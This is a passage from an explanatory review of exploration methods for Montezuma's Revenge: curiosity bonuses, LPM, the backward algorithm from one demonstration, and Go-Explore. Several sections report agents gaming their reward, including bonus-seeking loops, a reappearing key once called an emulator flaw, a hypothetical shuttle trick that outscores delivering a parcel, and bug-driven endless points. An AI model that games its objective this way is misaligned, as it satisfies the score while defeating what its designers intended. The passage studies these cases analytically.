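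The game score would not have shown this behavior, so only someone watching the game could notice it. The agent had already earned its points and would keep them whether it danced with the skull, stood still, or was killed. The bonus rewarded rare situations, while the researchers wanted progress through the pyramid.

Such a mismatch is often hard to notice in games because designers tend to award points when something new happens. In the *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, agents trained on curiosity alone beat random play in 70% or 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how the algorithm represented the screen. In Breakout, for example, hitting more bricks creates new patterns and earns points. Losing all lives resets the bricks to a familiar pattern, so a curious agent tries to stay alive.

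When curious agents controlled both paddles in two-player Pong, they had no reward for winning points. Instead of trying to end rallies as players normally do, they learned to keep the ball in play for longer and longer. Eventually the rallies lasted so long that the screen began cycling through colors and the game stopped responding.

### Bonuses on the other Atari games

Researchers usually tuned their bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge before trying them on other games. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested whether the gains carried over. They added each bonus to the same Rainbow agent, trained it for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and averaged five runs on each of 60 games. Their baseline was Rainbow exploring only through occasional random actions. They also tested Noisy Networks, which add randomness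 to the agent's network weights instead of adding a bonus to the reward.

The table gives some of the final scores. The first seven games are those researchers had classified as hard-exploration games with sparse rewards. ICM is a prediction-error bonus that focuses on what the agent can control.

| Game | Random actions only | RND | Pseudo-counts | ICM | Noisy Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
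| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Pitfall | −5 | −2 | −7 | −36 | −16 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
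| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 20,898 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND and pseudo-counts scored more than six times the baseline. On the other six hard games, no bonus in the table gave a clear improvement, and on Gravitar every bonus did worse than random actions alone. Across all 60 games, the bonuses helped on a few and hurt by roughly as much on others. Noisy Networks gave the most consistent improvement, though they scored much lower than RND on Montezuma's Revenge.

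Ali Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and pseudo-counts on five easier games, but the bonuses still helped little outside a few games, so tuning on one game didn't fully explain their weak results. When the researchers extended training to 1 billion frames, scores on the hard games mostly leveled off or fell, and only RND improved on Montezuma's Revenge.

They suggest that better learning algorithms may account for more of the recent progress on Montezuma's Revenge than better bonuses do. This is plausible for the gains from one bonus to the next, since RND barely beat the older pseudo-counts when both used Rainbow. But better algorithms can't explain the jump from 780 without a bonus to about 5,000 with one, because the learning algorithm was the same in both cases. The test may also understate how well RND works. In an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods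 on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) note that they used only RND's bonus formula and left out other techniques that had been critical to its original score.

The study still exposed a flaw in how researchers evaluate exploration methods. When they tune a method on Montezuma's Revenge and report its score on the same game, the method can seem to explore well in general when it only suits that game. Testing on games not used for tuning addresses this problem.

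Even the success of pseudo-counts on Seaquest is hard to interpret. Ali Taïga and colleagues reprint a classification of Atari games that lists Seaquest, Kangaroo and six other games under "score exploit", and a higher score on such a game is weak evidence of better play.

### Paying for progress in prediction

An agent can also earn its bonus for *reducing* its prediction errors. Television static then earns no bonus, because the agent can't get better at predicting it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to 1991. Its own method, AMA, estimates how much of each error is due to noise and subtracts that part. Burda and colleagues had considered rewarding improvement when they designed RND, but found that such methods required a lot of computation at scale.

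Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer a cheaper version called learning-progress monitoring, or LPM. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates how large the error would have been before the first network's latest update. The bonus is the difference on a logarithmic scale:

$$r_t^{\text{bonus}} = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \text{MSE}_t,$$

where $o_t$ and $a_t$ are the current observation and action, $g$ is the second network's estimate of the earlier log error, and MSE is the current mean squared error. If training cuts the expected error from 0.25 to 0.10, the bonus is $\ln(0.25/0.10)$, or about 0.92. If the error stays at 0.25, as with the coin, the bonus is zero.

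Hou and colleagues tested LPM in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. When one wall showed random pixels, the agent reached 1,434 places with LPM, more than with any other method tested. LPM also had the highest count, 1,340, when an idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did slightly better than LPM.

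They also measured how much of the range of possible positions and speeds an agent explored in MountainCar, a simple control task, with and without an action that produced random observations. The table shows this percentage, averaged over five runs. The ensemble method rewards the agent when several predictors disagree.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% |
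| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in controllable features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

LPM lost the least with noise, but its lead over the ensemble was small compared with the variation between runs. Without noise, four of the six other methods in the full comparison explored more than LPM.

On Atari, LPM scored best in four of six settings (three games, each with and without added noise). Noise lowered its score by 3.9% on Space Invaders and 4.7% on Up'n Down, and barely changed it on Ms. Pac-Man. These results are better evidence of resistance to noise than of success at hard exploration, because the classification reprinted by Ali Taïga and colleagues lists Space Invaders and Up'n Down as easy to explore. On Montezuma's Revenge, LPM began to score meaningfully within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

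Rewarding learning has some theoretical support. Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain, with no discounting of later gains, always favors the better explorer when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each some initial probability. But they also show that some information-gain rewards can favor worse exploration. Hou and colleagues prove a link between LPM's bonus and information gain, but their proof assumes a simple bell-curve model of noise, and they say the analysis is hard without it. LPM also doesn't distinguish useful knowledge from trivia, so its agent could keep exploring irrelevant details if there were an endless supply of them to learn.

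### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two reasons why bonus-driven agents stall even without a noisy TV. The first, which they call *detachment*, is losing track of a promising place to explore. The agent uses up a state's bonus by visiting it, so the bonus can't lead the agent back along a familiar route. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes, explores half of the western one, then wanders east and explores the entire eastern maze. Part of the western maze remains unexplored, but the agent has already used up the bonus on the way there. It may also have forgotten the route, since neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones.

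*Derailment* happens when the agent tries to return to a promising place but random exploratory actions throw it off course. Suppose a route requires 200 exact actions and any random action ruins the attempt. If 1% of actions are random, the agent completes the route about 13% of the time. At 5%, it succeeds about once in 29,000 attempts. In real games, the agent can recover from some mistakes, but derailment still becomes more likely as routes get longer and require more precision.

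The evidence for this diagnosis is suggestive. *Never Give Up*, a later exploration method, starts from the same observation that once a state is no longer novel, the bonus gives the agent no reason to return to it, whatever the agent might learn beyond it. Ali Taïga and colleagues found plateaus in longer training, which fits this account, though they note that settings tuned for 1 billion frames would probably have done better. The most direct test comes from robotics, where a count-based agent failed to grasp an object reliably, and Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this failure mainly to derailment.

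However, an agent doesn't need an archive of visited states to deal with a fading bonus. *Never Give Up* also rewards states that are new within the current episode, so part of the bonus returns each time the game restarts. Agent57 built on this method and beat the human baseline on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall without sticky actions.

Burda and colleagues had a different explanation for why RND rarely finished level 1. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The agent must enter a room behind two locked doors, so it has to save two keys. But opening doors that are easier to find gives points immediately, and the agent usually uses its keys there. The game's own reward is therefore deceptive, and the novelty bonus was too small to overcome it. Since the best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms, the shortage of keys explains its failure to finish the level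 better than detachment does.

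## Learning Montezuma's Revenge backward from one demonstration

A recording of a person finishing the first level shows how to get past the key shortage that usually stopped RND. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used one such recording to train an agent that scored 74,500 points, more than any earlier published result. The agent practiced from starting points along the recorded route and learned from the game score rather than by copying the recording.

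### Starting near the end of the game

The method, known as the backward algorithm, needs a recorded game in which the emulator's full state is available at every step. It works as follows:

1. Load a state from near the end of the demonstration and let the agent play on from there.
2. Train the agent on the game score with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case PPO.
3. Count an attempt as a success if the agent scores at least as much from that point on as the demonstrator did.
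4. When at least 20% of attempts succeed, move the starting point slightly earlier.
5. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

The route to the first key has five parts: a ladder, a rope, a second ladder, the skull and a third ladder. If each part had a one-in-ten chance of success, an agent at the normal start would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. An agent that starts at the foot of the third ladder would reach it once in ten attempts. Once the agent can climb that ladder reliably, the algorithm can move its starting point back to just before the skull, where it again has only one new part to learn.

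A saved state also includes the keys the player is carrying, so an agent that starts just in front of the level's last two locked doors already holds the keys the human kept for them. It can learn how valuable the keys are there before it faces the easier doors, so it should be less likely to use them on those doors for quick points.

Salimans and Chen ran 1,024 copies of the game in parallel, with starting points spread over a small stretch of the demonstration. The agent's network has a memory of recent events, so before each attempt the program fills that memory by replaying the demonstrator's few moves just before the starting point. It excludes those moves from training.

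Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, had already started agents from states a human had reached, but they did not move the starting point gradually backward. Salimans and Chen found this gradual movement vital for getting any benefit from the demonstration. They also tried moving the starting point on a fixed schedule, but got good results on Montezuma's Revenge only when they moved it according to the agent's success.

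### From exponential to quadratic time

Salimans and Chen explain the gain with a toy problem called the *blind cliff walk*. It works like the earlier chain of $N$ two-way choices with a reward only at the end, but a wrong choice sends the agent over the cliff and back to the start. The agent can't use what it learns in one state to choose correctly in another.

An agent that acts at random from the normal start takes an average of $2^{N+1} - 2$ steps to first reach the reward, or 2,097,150 steps when $N = 20$.

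Now suppose the agent trains backward and remembers the result of every attempt. When it starts $k$ steps from the end, it already knows the last $k - 1$ actions and has to guess only one. Half the time it guesses right and finishes in $k$ steps. Otherwise it wastes one step on the fall and then finishes in $k$ steps, so the average is $k + \tfrac12$. Adding up all the starting points gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(k + \tfrac12\right) = \frac{N^2}{2} + N,$$

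which is 220 steps for $N = 20$.

| Length of walk, $N$ | Steps to first reward, normal start | Steps to learn the walk, backward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,046 | 60 |
| 20 | 2,097,150 | 220 |
| 100 | about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ | 5,100 |

A real learning algorithm needs more than one or two attempts per state, so its totals are higher. Salimans and Chen ran a standard one and found the same pattern, with the time to solve the walk growing exponentially from the normal start and quadratically with backward training. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), had described the growth with backward training as linear. The number of attempts in this calculation does grow linearly, averaging $1.5N$, but the attempts get longer as the start moves back.

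This saving is possible because a human has already done the exploring. OpenAI made the same point and concluded that finding the rewarding actions in Montezuma's Revenge is harder than learning to repeat them. The agent's score of 74,500 is therefore not comparable with the scores of agents that explore from scratch.

The cliff walk also leaves out a difficulty of the real game, because its agent always lands in exactly the states it has practiced. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent chose actions at different intervals from the recording and with some randomness, so it could rarely reproduce a later state of the demonstration exactly and had to cope with similar ones. It did this well in Montezuma's Revenge but much less well in Gravitar and Pitfall, where Salimans and Chen could not find settings that worked for the whole demonstration.

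### The score with and without disturbance

Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novices at the game, recorded the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. They scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes of play. Expert players report scores more than ten times as high without such tools. The agent scored 74,500 points in about 12 minutes.

Training took two weeks on 128 GPUs and used about 50 billion frames, equivalent to about 26 years of play at normal speed. This took too much computation to repeat often enough to measure how consistent the method was. According to the notes accompanying the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, some runs failed, and the successful one had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through.

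The trained agent still matched the demonstrator's final score in most games when they began with up to 30 idle steps (no-ops). With sticky actions, its average score fell 87%, to about 10,000 points. When 1% of its actions were random, it averaged 8,400. Salimans and Chen report anecdotally that such disturbances also significantly reduce human scores, but by less.

The agent had learned to play well only close to the route it had practiced. It had not simply memorized button presses, since it chose its actions with a little randomness and never played exactly the same game twice. With sticky actions, it scored about the same as RND, which averaged 10,070 in its largest experiment without any demonstration. But RND had trained with sticky actions, and this agent had not.

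Later results suggest that the weakness came more from the training conditions than from the backward algorithm. Mhammedi and Cohan used backward training, with sticky actions on throughout, for the agents that averaged 196,312 points. They also replaced the human demonstration with routes found by their own search program, gave each agent ten routes, and divided each route into ten segments for training. Ecoffet and colleagues had earlier used the backward algorithm in the robustification step of Go-Explore.

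### The key that reappeared

The agent mostly followed the demonstrator's route, but at one point a key that had already been taken reappeared, and the agent used it to continue by a different route. This happens at 4:25 in a double-speed video, or almost nine minutes into the game.

According to the notes with the code, the agent "learns to exploit a flaw in the emulator" to bring the key back. In their paper, Salimans and Chen instead call this a feature of the game that they had not known about, and say that the key reappears once enough time has passed. Both accounts describe the same agent and the same moment in the video.

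*Specification Gaming Examples* is a public list of cases in which AI systems satisfied the wording of an objective without doing what their designers intended. It still uses the older description of the key's return as an emulator flaw, but adds that the return may be intentional.

Mhammedi and Cohan side with the later description. They write that the key in the first room returns after a delay, and call this "a feature of the game, not a bug". They argue that some levels require this key more than once, so a player sometimes has to wait for it. If so, the game's makers almost certainly intended the key to return. The argument is a little weaker because the speedrunner Lobsterzelda (2019), in *Lobsterzelda's A2600 Montezuma's Revenge in 03:00.55*, describes routes through all three levels that use other keys and never wait for the first one to return. But those routes aren't evidence of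 a bug. Showing that the emulator was at fault would require a test in which the key doesn't return on an original console, and neither the notes nor the paper reports one.

On this evidence, the reappearing key is not an environment fault. It is not much of a score exploit either, because the agent used the key as intended, to get further through the pyramid.

Salimans and Chen do not report how many of the agent's points came from the key, and neither do the later accounts. They attribute the agent's 3,000-point lead over the demonstration to extra diamonds. One extra key and one extra door would add 400 points, about 0.5% of the total. The indirect effect could be larger if the new route saved time or led to more diamonds. Measuring it would require retraining the agent in a version of the game where the key never returns.

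The key matters more to some later agents. Several of Mhammedi and Cohan's highest-scoring agents walk back and forth between the first room and its neighbor until the key reappears, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. This can finish a level faster, and Mhammedi and Cohan credit it for the especially high scores of their best runs, the highest of which averaged 263,111. Combined with a separate bug, however, the reappearing key can give an agent endless points without any progress.

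### Maximizing the score or copying the player

The backward algorithm uses the demonstration to choose starting points and to set a score for the agent to match. It never checks whether the agent plays like the demonstrator. An attempt that starts at time $\tau$ succeeds if

$$\sum_{t \ge \tau} r_t \;\ge\; \sum_{t \ge \tau} \tilde r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's reward and $\tilde r_t$ the demonstrator's. Any way of earning the points will do, and PPO continues to favor higher scores after the agent has drawn level. Restored states probably made the key easier to find, too. A saved state includes the game's progress up to that moment, so an agent that started several minutes in did not have to survive those minutes before a key could return.

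The corridor with the parcel shows how this can help or harm. Suppose a person carries the parcel straight to the door, and the agent that changes one move at a time trains backward from this demonstration. Without the lamp, it learns to go right from cell 9, then from cell 8, and so on back to cell 2. The demonstration thus helps the agent overcome the deceptive reward, and it delivers the parcel and ends with 92 points.

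With the lamp in place, the person scores 95 points. The agent can match that score and then, by changing the move in cell 9 to "left", discover the shuttle that earns 191. The shuttle passes the test because 191 is more than 95, even though the agent no longer delivers the parcel. A good demonstration therefore doesn't protect against a misspecified reward if the agent only has to match the demonstration's score.

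Imitation methods give the agent a reason to stay closer to the human. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, or DQfD, trains an agent on the score and also pushes it to prefer the demonstrator's actions. A successor called Ape-X DQfD combines a more sophisticated form of Q-learning with a term that makes the recorded actions more likely. Another method learns from YouTube videos of the game, which don't show the player's button presses, by training the agent to reach the same states as the player in the video. Salimans and Chen compare the published scores:

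| Method | Use of human play | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DQfD | prefer the recorded actions | 4,739.6 |
| Ape-X DQfD | make the recorded actions more likely | 29,384 |
| YouTube videos | reach the states seen in the video | 41,098 |
| Backward algorithm | start from recorded states, match the score | 74,500 |

"Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration" notes that the field had no standard test for this setting and that the methods added different amounts of randomness to the agent's actions. The methods also used different demonstrations, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of copying a demonstration less closely.

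Imitation doesn't need to load saved states, so it can work where an agent must always start from the beginning. It also discourages strategies the demonstrator didn't use. An agent that waits for a key the demonstrator never waited for loses some of its imitation reward, so it will wait only if the extra points outweigh the loss. This would have discouraged the use of the reappearing key, but it would equally discourage a harmful trick like the shuttle, unless the demonstrator had used that trick too.

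OpenAI presented the freedom to depart from the demonstration as a strength, because the method directly optimizes "what we care about — the game score". By that standard, using the reappearing key was good play. But the notes with the code described it as exploiting a flaw, a judgment evidently based on some idea of proper play that the score did not capture. The paper dropped that description because of a fact about how the game works, which could not be learned from the score.

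## How Go-Explore solved Montezuma's Revenge

The backward algorithm needs a recording of a successful game to train an agent. Go-Explore makes its own recordings with a search program that presses buttons at random and keeps track of where they lead. Its exploration phase finds high-scoring sequences of actions, and its robustification phase then trains a neural network to reach similar scores under random disturbances.

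*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) announced the method on the Uber AI Labs blog. A preprint followed in 2019 and a paper in *Nature* in 2021. The versions differ in their settings and test rules, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### The exploration phase

The archive starts with one entry, the beginning of the game. Each entry stands for a cell, a group of similar states, and stores the best known route to that cell, the emulator state at the end of the route, the score so far and the route's length. The program then repeats four steps:

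1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, usually with a preference for cells that look promising.
2. Return to it by loading its saved emulator state.
3. Explore from there with up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add every new cell to the archive. If the program has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the old entry.

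The program acts once every four frames, so 100 actions last just under seven seconds. It typically holds the same action for more than a second. This phase uses no neural network.

The chain of 100 two-way choices, with a reward only at the end, shows why this helps so much. Suppose that each correct choice leads to a visibly different screen, which gets its own cell, and that a wrong choice ends the attempt. The program picks a stored cell at random, with no preference, and tries one random action. It makes progress only if it picks the furthest cell and also guesses right. With $k$ cells in the archive, that takes $2k$ attempts on average, so a chain of $N$ choices takes

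$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} 2k = N(N+1)$$

attempts, or 10,100 for $N = 100$. Random play from the start needs about $10^{30}$.

Much of the saving comes from loading states. If the program had to replay the stored actions to get back to a cell, the same search would take $N(N+1)(N+2)/3 = 343{,}400$ steps, 34 times as many. In the real game, Lehman and colleagues solved the first level 45 times faster by loading states than by replaying the routes.

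This calculation doesn't use the reward, but the program does need progress to be visible on the screen. In the real algorithm, the score matters mainly in step 4 and in choosing which route to pass on to robustification, so a deceptive reward can do little to stop the search. In the corridor with the parcel, for example, Go-Explore would keep the cells on the way to the door however badly they scored. But it would have no way to handle the lamp. Each extra loop past the lamp adds 2 points, so step 4 would keep replacing the route to cell 8 with a longer one that loops again.

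### Grouping screens into cells

If every distinct screen had its own cell, the archive would fill with near-copies of the same few places. To prevent this, in 2019 Ecoffet and colleagues converted each frame to grayscale, shrank it from 160 by 210 pixels to 11 by 8, and rounded the brightness of each remaining pixel to one of about eight levels. Two screens belong to the same cell if all 88 pixels match. Each of those pixels averages a patch of roughly 15 by 26 original pixels, so a small movement often leaves the cell unchanged, but a different room usually still looks different.

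This version uses no domain knowledge in the sense that the program isn't told what a room or a key is. But the researchers chose the picture size and the number of gray levels by trying many combinations, so the cells were tuned to the benchmark.

The 2021 version chooses these settings automatically and revises them as the search goes on. It takes a sample of recent frames, tries different picture sizes and gray levels, and keeps the combination with the highest value of

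$$O = \frac{H}{\sqrt{\left|\,n/T - 1\right| + 1}}.$$

$n$ is the number of cells that the sample falls into, and $T$ is a target number. $H$ measures how evenly the frames are spread over the cells, from about 0 if nearly all of them land in one cell to 1 if every cell gets the same number. With a target of 100 cells, an even spread over exactly 100 scores 1. An even spread over 400 scores only 0.5, because the archive would grow too fast. If there are 100 cells but one holds 90% of the frames, the score is 0.17, and most new frames would count as already seen. Using this procedure, Ecoffet and colleagues found routes that beat the average human score on all 55 Atari games they tried, which suggests that shrunken frames are useful well beyond Montezuma's Revenge.

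The other kind of cell uses domain knowledge. In the 2019 version, a cell for Montezuma's Revenge recorded the explorer's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level, and the rooms where the agent had found the keys it was holding. The 2018 version recorded only the number of keys. Simple hand-written code extracted all this from the screen. It located the explorer by a color that appears nowhere else on the screen and inferred a change of room when the explorer jumped from one edge to the other. The final neural network plays from pixels and never receives this information.

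Including the keys in the cells helps Go-Explore avoid the shortage of keys that usually stopped RND on the first level. Reaching a spot with two keys and reaching it with none count as separate cells, so a higher-scoring route that spent the keys can't overwrite one that saved them. With these cells, Go-Explore solved level 1 after 58 million frames on average. With cells based on downscaled images, it needed an average of 640 million frames in the runs that solved the level, and 43% of runs still hadn't solved it when they ended at 1.2 billion.

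### Choosing where to explore next

In the 2021 version, a cell's chance of selection is generally proportional to

$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C + 1}},$$

where $C$ is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that passed through the cell. Take an archive of three cells with 3, 24 and 99 visits. Their weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8, so the program picks them with probabilities of 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%.

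Suppose an archive has 1,000 old cells with 9,999 visits each and one newer cell with 3 visits. The old cells have a weight of 0.01 each, or 10 in total, and the newer cell has a weight of 0.5. The program therefore picks the newer cell 4.8% of the time, almost 50 times as often as if it chose uniformly.

This is nearly the same formula as the simplest curiosity bonus, $1/\sqrt{n}$, but here it guides the search program instead of rewarding an agent. Go-Explore directly loads the state at the end of a route, so familiar cells along the way can't cause detachment.

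The 2019 formula was weaker because it added a constant of 1 to every cell's score, which made the selection probabilities more uniform. In the example, it gives the newer cell a probability of about 0.4% if the program has never chosen that cell and has chosen each old cell 1,000 times.

When given domain knowledge, the 2019 program ignored visit counts on Montezuma's Revenge. It gave each cell a base score of 1 and added 10 if the archive held no cell at the same spot with more keys. It added smaller amounts if the cell had unexplored neighbors, then divided the total by 10 for each level the cell was below the highest level reached. So the researchers used their knowledge both to define which situations the program distinguished and to steer it toward keys and higher levels.

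### Robustification

The exploration phase runs in the deterministic emulator and produces fixed sequences of button presses, which would fail under sticky actions. The robustification phase uses these sequences as demonstrations for the backward algorithm and trains with sticky actions turned on.

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues found this unreliable with a single demonstration. Only 40% of their attempts on routes through level 1 succeeded. Because search programs can produce any number of demonstrations, the researchers changed the algorithm to practice on ten at once. The agent then had to match only one of the ten from the start of the game, and all five attempts succeeded. The resulting agents finished level 1 in 99.8% of test games.

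Making a solution reliable took more frames than finding one. An average robustification run used 4.35 billion frames, compared with 1.2 billion for an exploration run, and also needed recordings from ten successful exploration runs.

For the version with domain knowledge, the researchers cut the demonstrations off at the end of level 3. These scored between 35,200 and 51,900 points, well below the 71,500 points of the human recording that Salimans and Chen had used. Agents trained on these shorter, lower-scoring demonstrations still did far better than those trained on the human recording, finishing 49.7 levels on average. The human recording never finishes level 3, and every later level is almost a copy of that one, so an agent that has learned to finish level 3 can usually keep going.

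### Scores from 2018 to 2021

The table gives the trained networks' average scores on Montezuma's Revenge, which are the scores to compare with those of other agents. The average human score is 4,753, expert players average 34,900, and the human world record used in these comparisons is about 1.2 million.

| Version | Random disturbance in the test | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
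|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 blog, first results | no-op starts | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| 2018 blog, same networks | sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| 2018 blog, retrained networks | sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| 2019 preprint | both | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| 2021 paper | both | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |

Between 2019 and 2021, Go-Explore's average score without domain knowledge rose by only 28 points, even though its method of making cells had changed. With domain knowledge, the average rose by a factor of 2.6 and passed the world record.

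These last numbers are less informative than they look, because once an agent can repeat level 3, its score mostly measures how fast it plays and how long it survives, with very little more to learn from it about exploration. In 2019 the best single run scored 18,003,200 points over 1,441 levels, lasting 28.7 hours of game time before the agent lost its last life. That is about 12,500 points and 72 seconds per level. Tests normally stop after 400,000 frames, a little under two hours, and at this pace an agent would score about 1.2 million points in that time. The 2021 agents averaged 1.7 million under the same limit, so they must have earned points about 50% faster.

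Rooms and levels are a better measure of progress than the score. In the 2019 exploration phase without domain knowledge, Go-Explore reached 35 rooms on average and solved level 1 in 57 of 100 runs, but level 2 in only one. With domain knowledge, it found 238 rooms and solved 9.1 levels on average. The game gives no points for reaching rooms, so these counts are nearly a separate measure of success, which Atari results usually lack. They rose with the score, except when a bug let Go-Explore collect points without finishing a level. This is good evidence that earlier agents failed because the reward was sparse and somewhat deceptive, and that for most of the game the score rewards what people would call playing well.

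### The dispute over what had been solved

Critics objected to the 2018 announcement almost immediately. The headline scores relied on domain knowledge, and the tests used only no-op starts, whereas RND, the previous record holder, had been tested with sticky actions. Go-Explore had also explored a deterministic version of the game and could load saved states at will, while RND had to start each game from the beginning, with randomness throughout.

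The complaint about the test was the easiest to settle, and Lehman and colleagues settled it within about two weeks. When they ran their existing networks with sticky actions, the average score fell by 45% for the version without domain knowledge and by 85% for the version with it. Retraining the networks with sticky actions recovered nearly all of the loss for the first version but only part of it for the second. The critics were right that the easier test had inflated the headline figure, but even the lowest new score, 19,540, was well above the previous best average of about 11,300.

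The researchers replied that the domain knowledge was minimal and easy to read off the screen, and that Go-Explore had beaten earlier methods without it. That is true, but the headlines would have looked very different without domain knowledge, which multiplied the average score by 15 in the 2019 results and by 40 in the 2021 results. Much of this increase comes from reaching the end of level 3, after which the points repeat, so it overstates how much the search itself improved.

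New test scores could not settle the argument over whether agents should be allowed to train without randomness. Lehman and colleagues distinguished between problems where an agent must cope with randomness only after training and problems where it must also do so while learning. For example, a robot that will search for disaster survivors can train in a simulator first, and they saw no reason to care whether that simulator was deterministic. They proposed a separate benchmark for each kind of problem. They had not tried Montezuma's Revenge with randomness during training, and they conceded that RND still had the best result on that version of the task.

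Some critics thought that letting the agent start from any state missed the purpose of the benchmark, because this is a very large advantage that a physical robot doesn't have. Researchers use Montezuma's Revenge because they hope a method that works there will also work elsewhere, so they deliberately give up some advantages the emulator offers. The critics also doubted that a solution found in a deterministic simulator would usually still work in a noisy one.

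Loading states isn't enough to solve the game. UCT, a tree search, can also load states, but it scores 0. Fractal Monte Carlo, another planner with full access to the emulator, reached 5,600 points. Ecoffet and colleagues note that both planners start over after every move and keep no lasting record of where they have been. Much of Go-Explore's success is therefore due to its archive.

Whether deterministic training is an evaluation loophole depends on which ability the benchmark should test. The 2019 and 2021 scores are fair evidence that the finished network plays well, because it faces sticky actions and has to react to the screen, but they don't show whether the method could have explored the game without reloading saved states.

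### The busy highway

Ecoffet and colleagues devised an example in which deterministic exploration would go wrong. A robot has to cross a busy highway. It can run straight across, which no policy can do reliably because the traffic is different every time, or take a longer route over a bridge, which always works. In a deterministic simulator the traffic is the same on every attempt, so some lucky sequence of moves gets the robot across. Because this route is shorter, it replaces the bridge route in the archive.

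Suppose the highway has six lanes, even the best policy gets across each lane only half the time, and reaching the far side is worth 100 points. In real traffic, the robot would survive the crossing once in 64 attempts and average 1.6 points, while the bridge would earn the full 100. But Go-Explore saves the state after each lane. If it always continues from the furthest lane, and a random attempt at the next one also succeeds half the time, it needs only about two tries per lane, or 12 in all. Both routes then score 100, so if the highway route takes 6 steps and the bridge takes 60, step 4 of the algorithm keeps the highway route.

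Robustification then gets stuck. The 2019 version moved the starting point back when at least 10% of attempts succeeded. The robot succeeds 12.5% of the time from three lanes before the far side but only 6.25% of the time from four, so the starting point stays at four lanes. None of the demonstrations includes the bridge.

The reward in this example is fine, since in real traffic the bridge earns the most points and is also what the designers want. The exploration phase goes wrong because it maximizes that reward in an environment where the traffic never changes. The failure is at least easy to notice, because the trained agent scores badly.

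Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running the exploration phase many times with different random seeds to see which routes keep working. The 2019 preprint proposed passing more routes to robustification, including some that use the bridge. In 2021 they reported that unrepeatable lucky routes had not been a major obstacle in their experiments. This is plausible for Montezuma's Revenge, where sticky actions delay the agent slightly but the skulls and lasers still follow regular patterns. The finding is less reassuring for environments where the dangers are random.

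### Go-Explore without loading states

The 2021 paper also answered the objection to loading states by testing a version that doesn't load them, policy-based Go-Explore. This version keeps the archive but has to play its way back to a cell, with sticky actions on from the start. It trains a neural network that receives the screen and a target cell, and it sets the cells on the stored route as targets one at a time. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell on the route and 3 for reaching the last one, in addition to the game's points. It may skip up to nine cells ahead, so it can find a better path.

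The rewards for reaching cells are intrinsic, but unlike a novelty bonus, they don't shrink when the agent repeats a route. If the agent gets stuck, the algorithm makes its actions more random until it makes progress again. Most of the randomness therefore occurs where the agent needs it and is less likely to throw it off course elsewhere.

After the agent arrives, a coin flip determines whether it explores by taking random actions, as before, or by using the network to head for further cells, including neighboring cells it hasn't reached yet. Early in training, the two methods worked equally well. By the end, the network had discovered about four times as many cells as random actions had, presumably because it had to learn how to climb a ladder only once.

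This version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames, without robustification. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that Go-Explore's performance is not merely a result of loading simulator states, and the experiment supports them. But they tested this version only with domain knowledge, so the comparison with RND is still uneven. DTSIL, a similar method that another team developed independently, is a closer match because it also used domain knowledge. After 3.2 billion frames each, policy-based Go-Explore was ahead of DTSIL by about 18,000 points, even though DTSIL was tested without sticky actions.

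### Letting a language model choose

In all these versions, people decided what makes a state worth keeping. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) used a language model, mainly GPT-4, to make that decision. The program describes the archived states to the model in words or pictures and prompts it to choose the most promising one. It loads that state, has the model choose the next few actions, and then prompts it to judge whether each state reached is "interestingly new" and belongs in the archive. For larger environments, the program can instead archive every state first and have the model remove the uninteresting ones.

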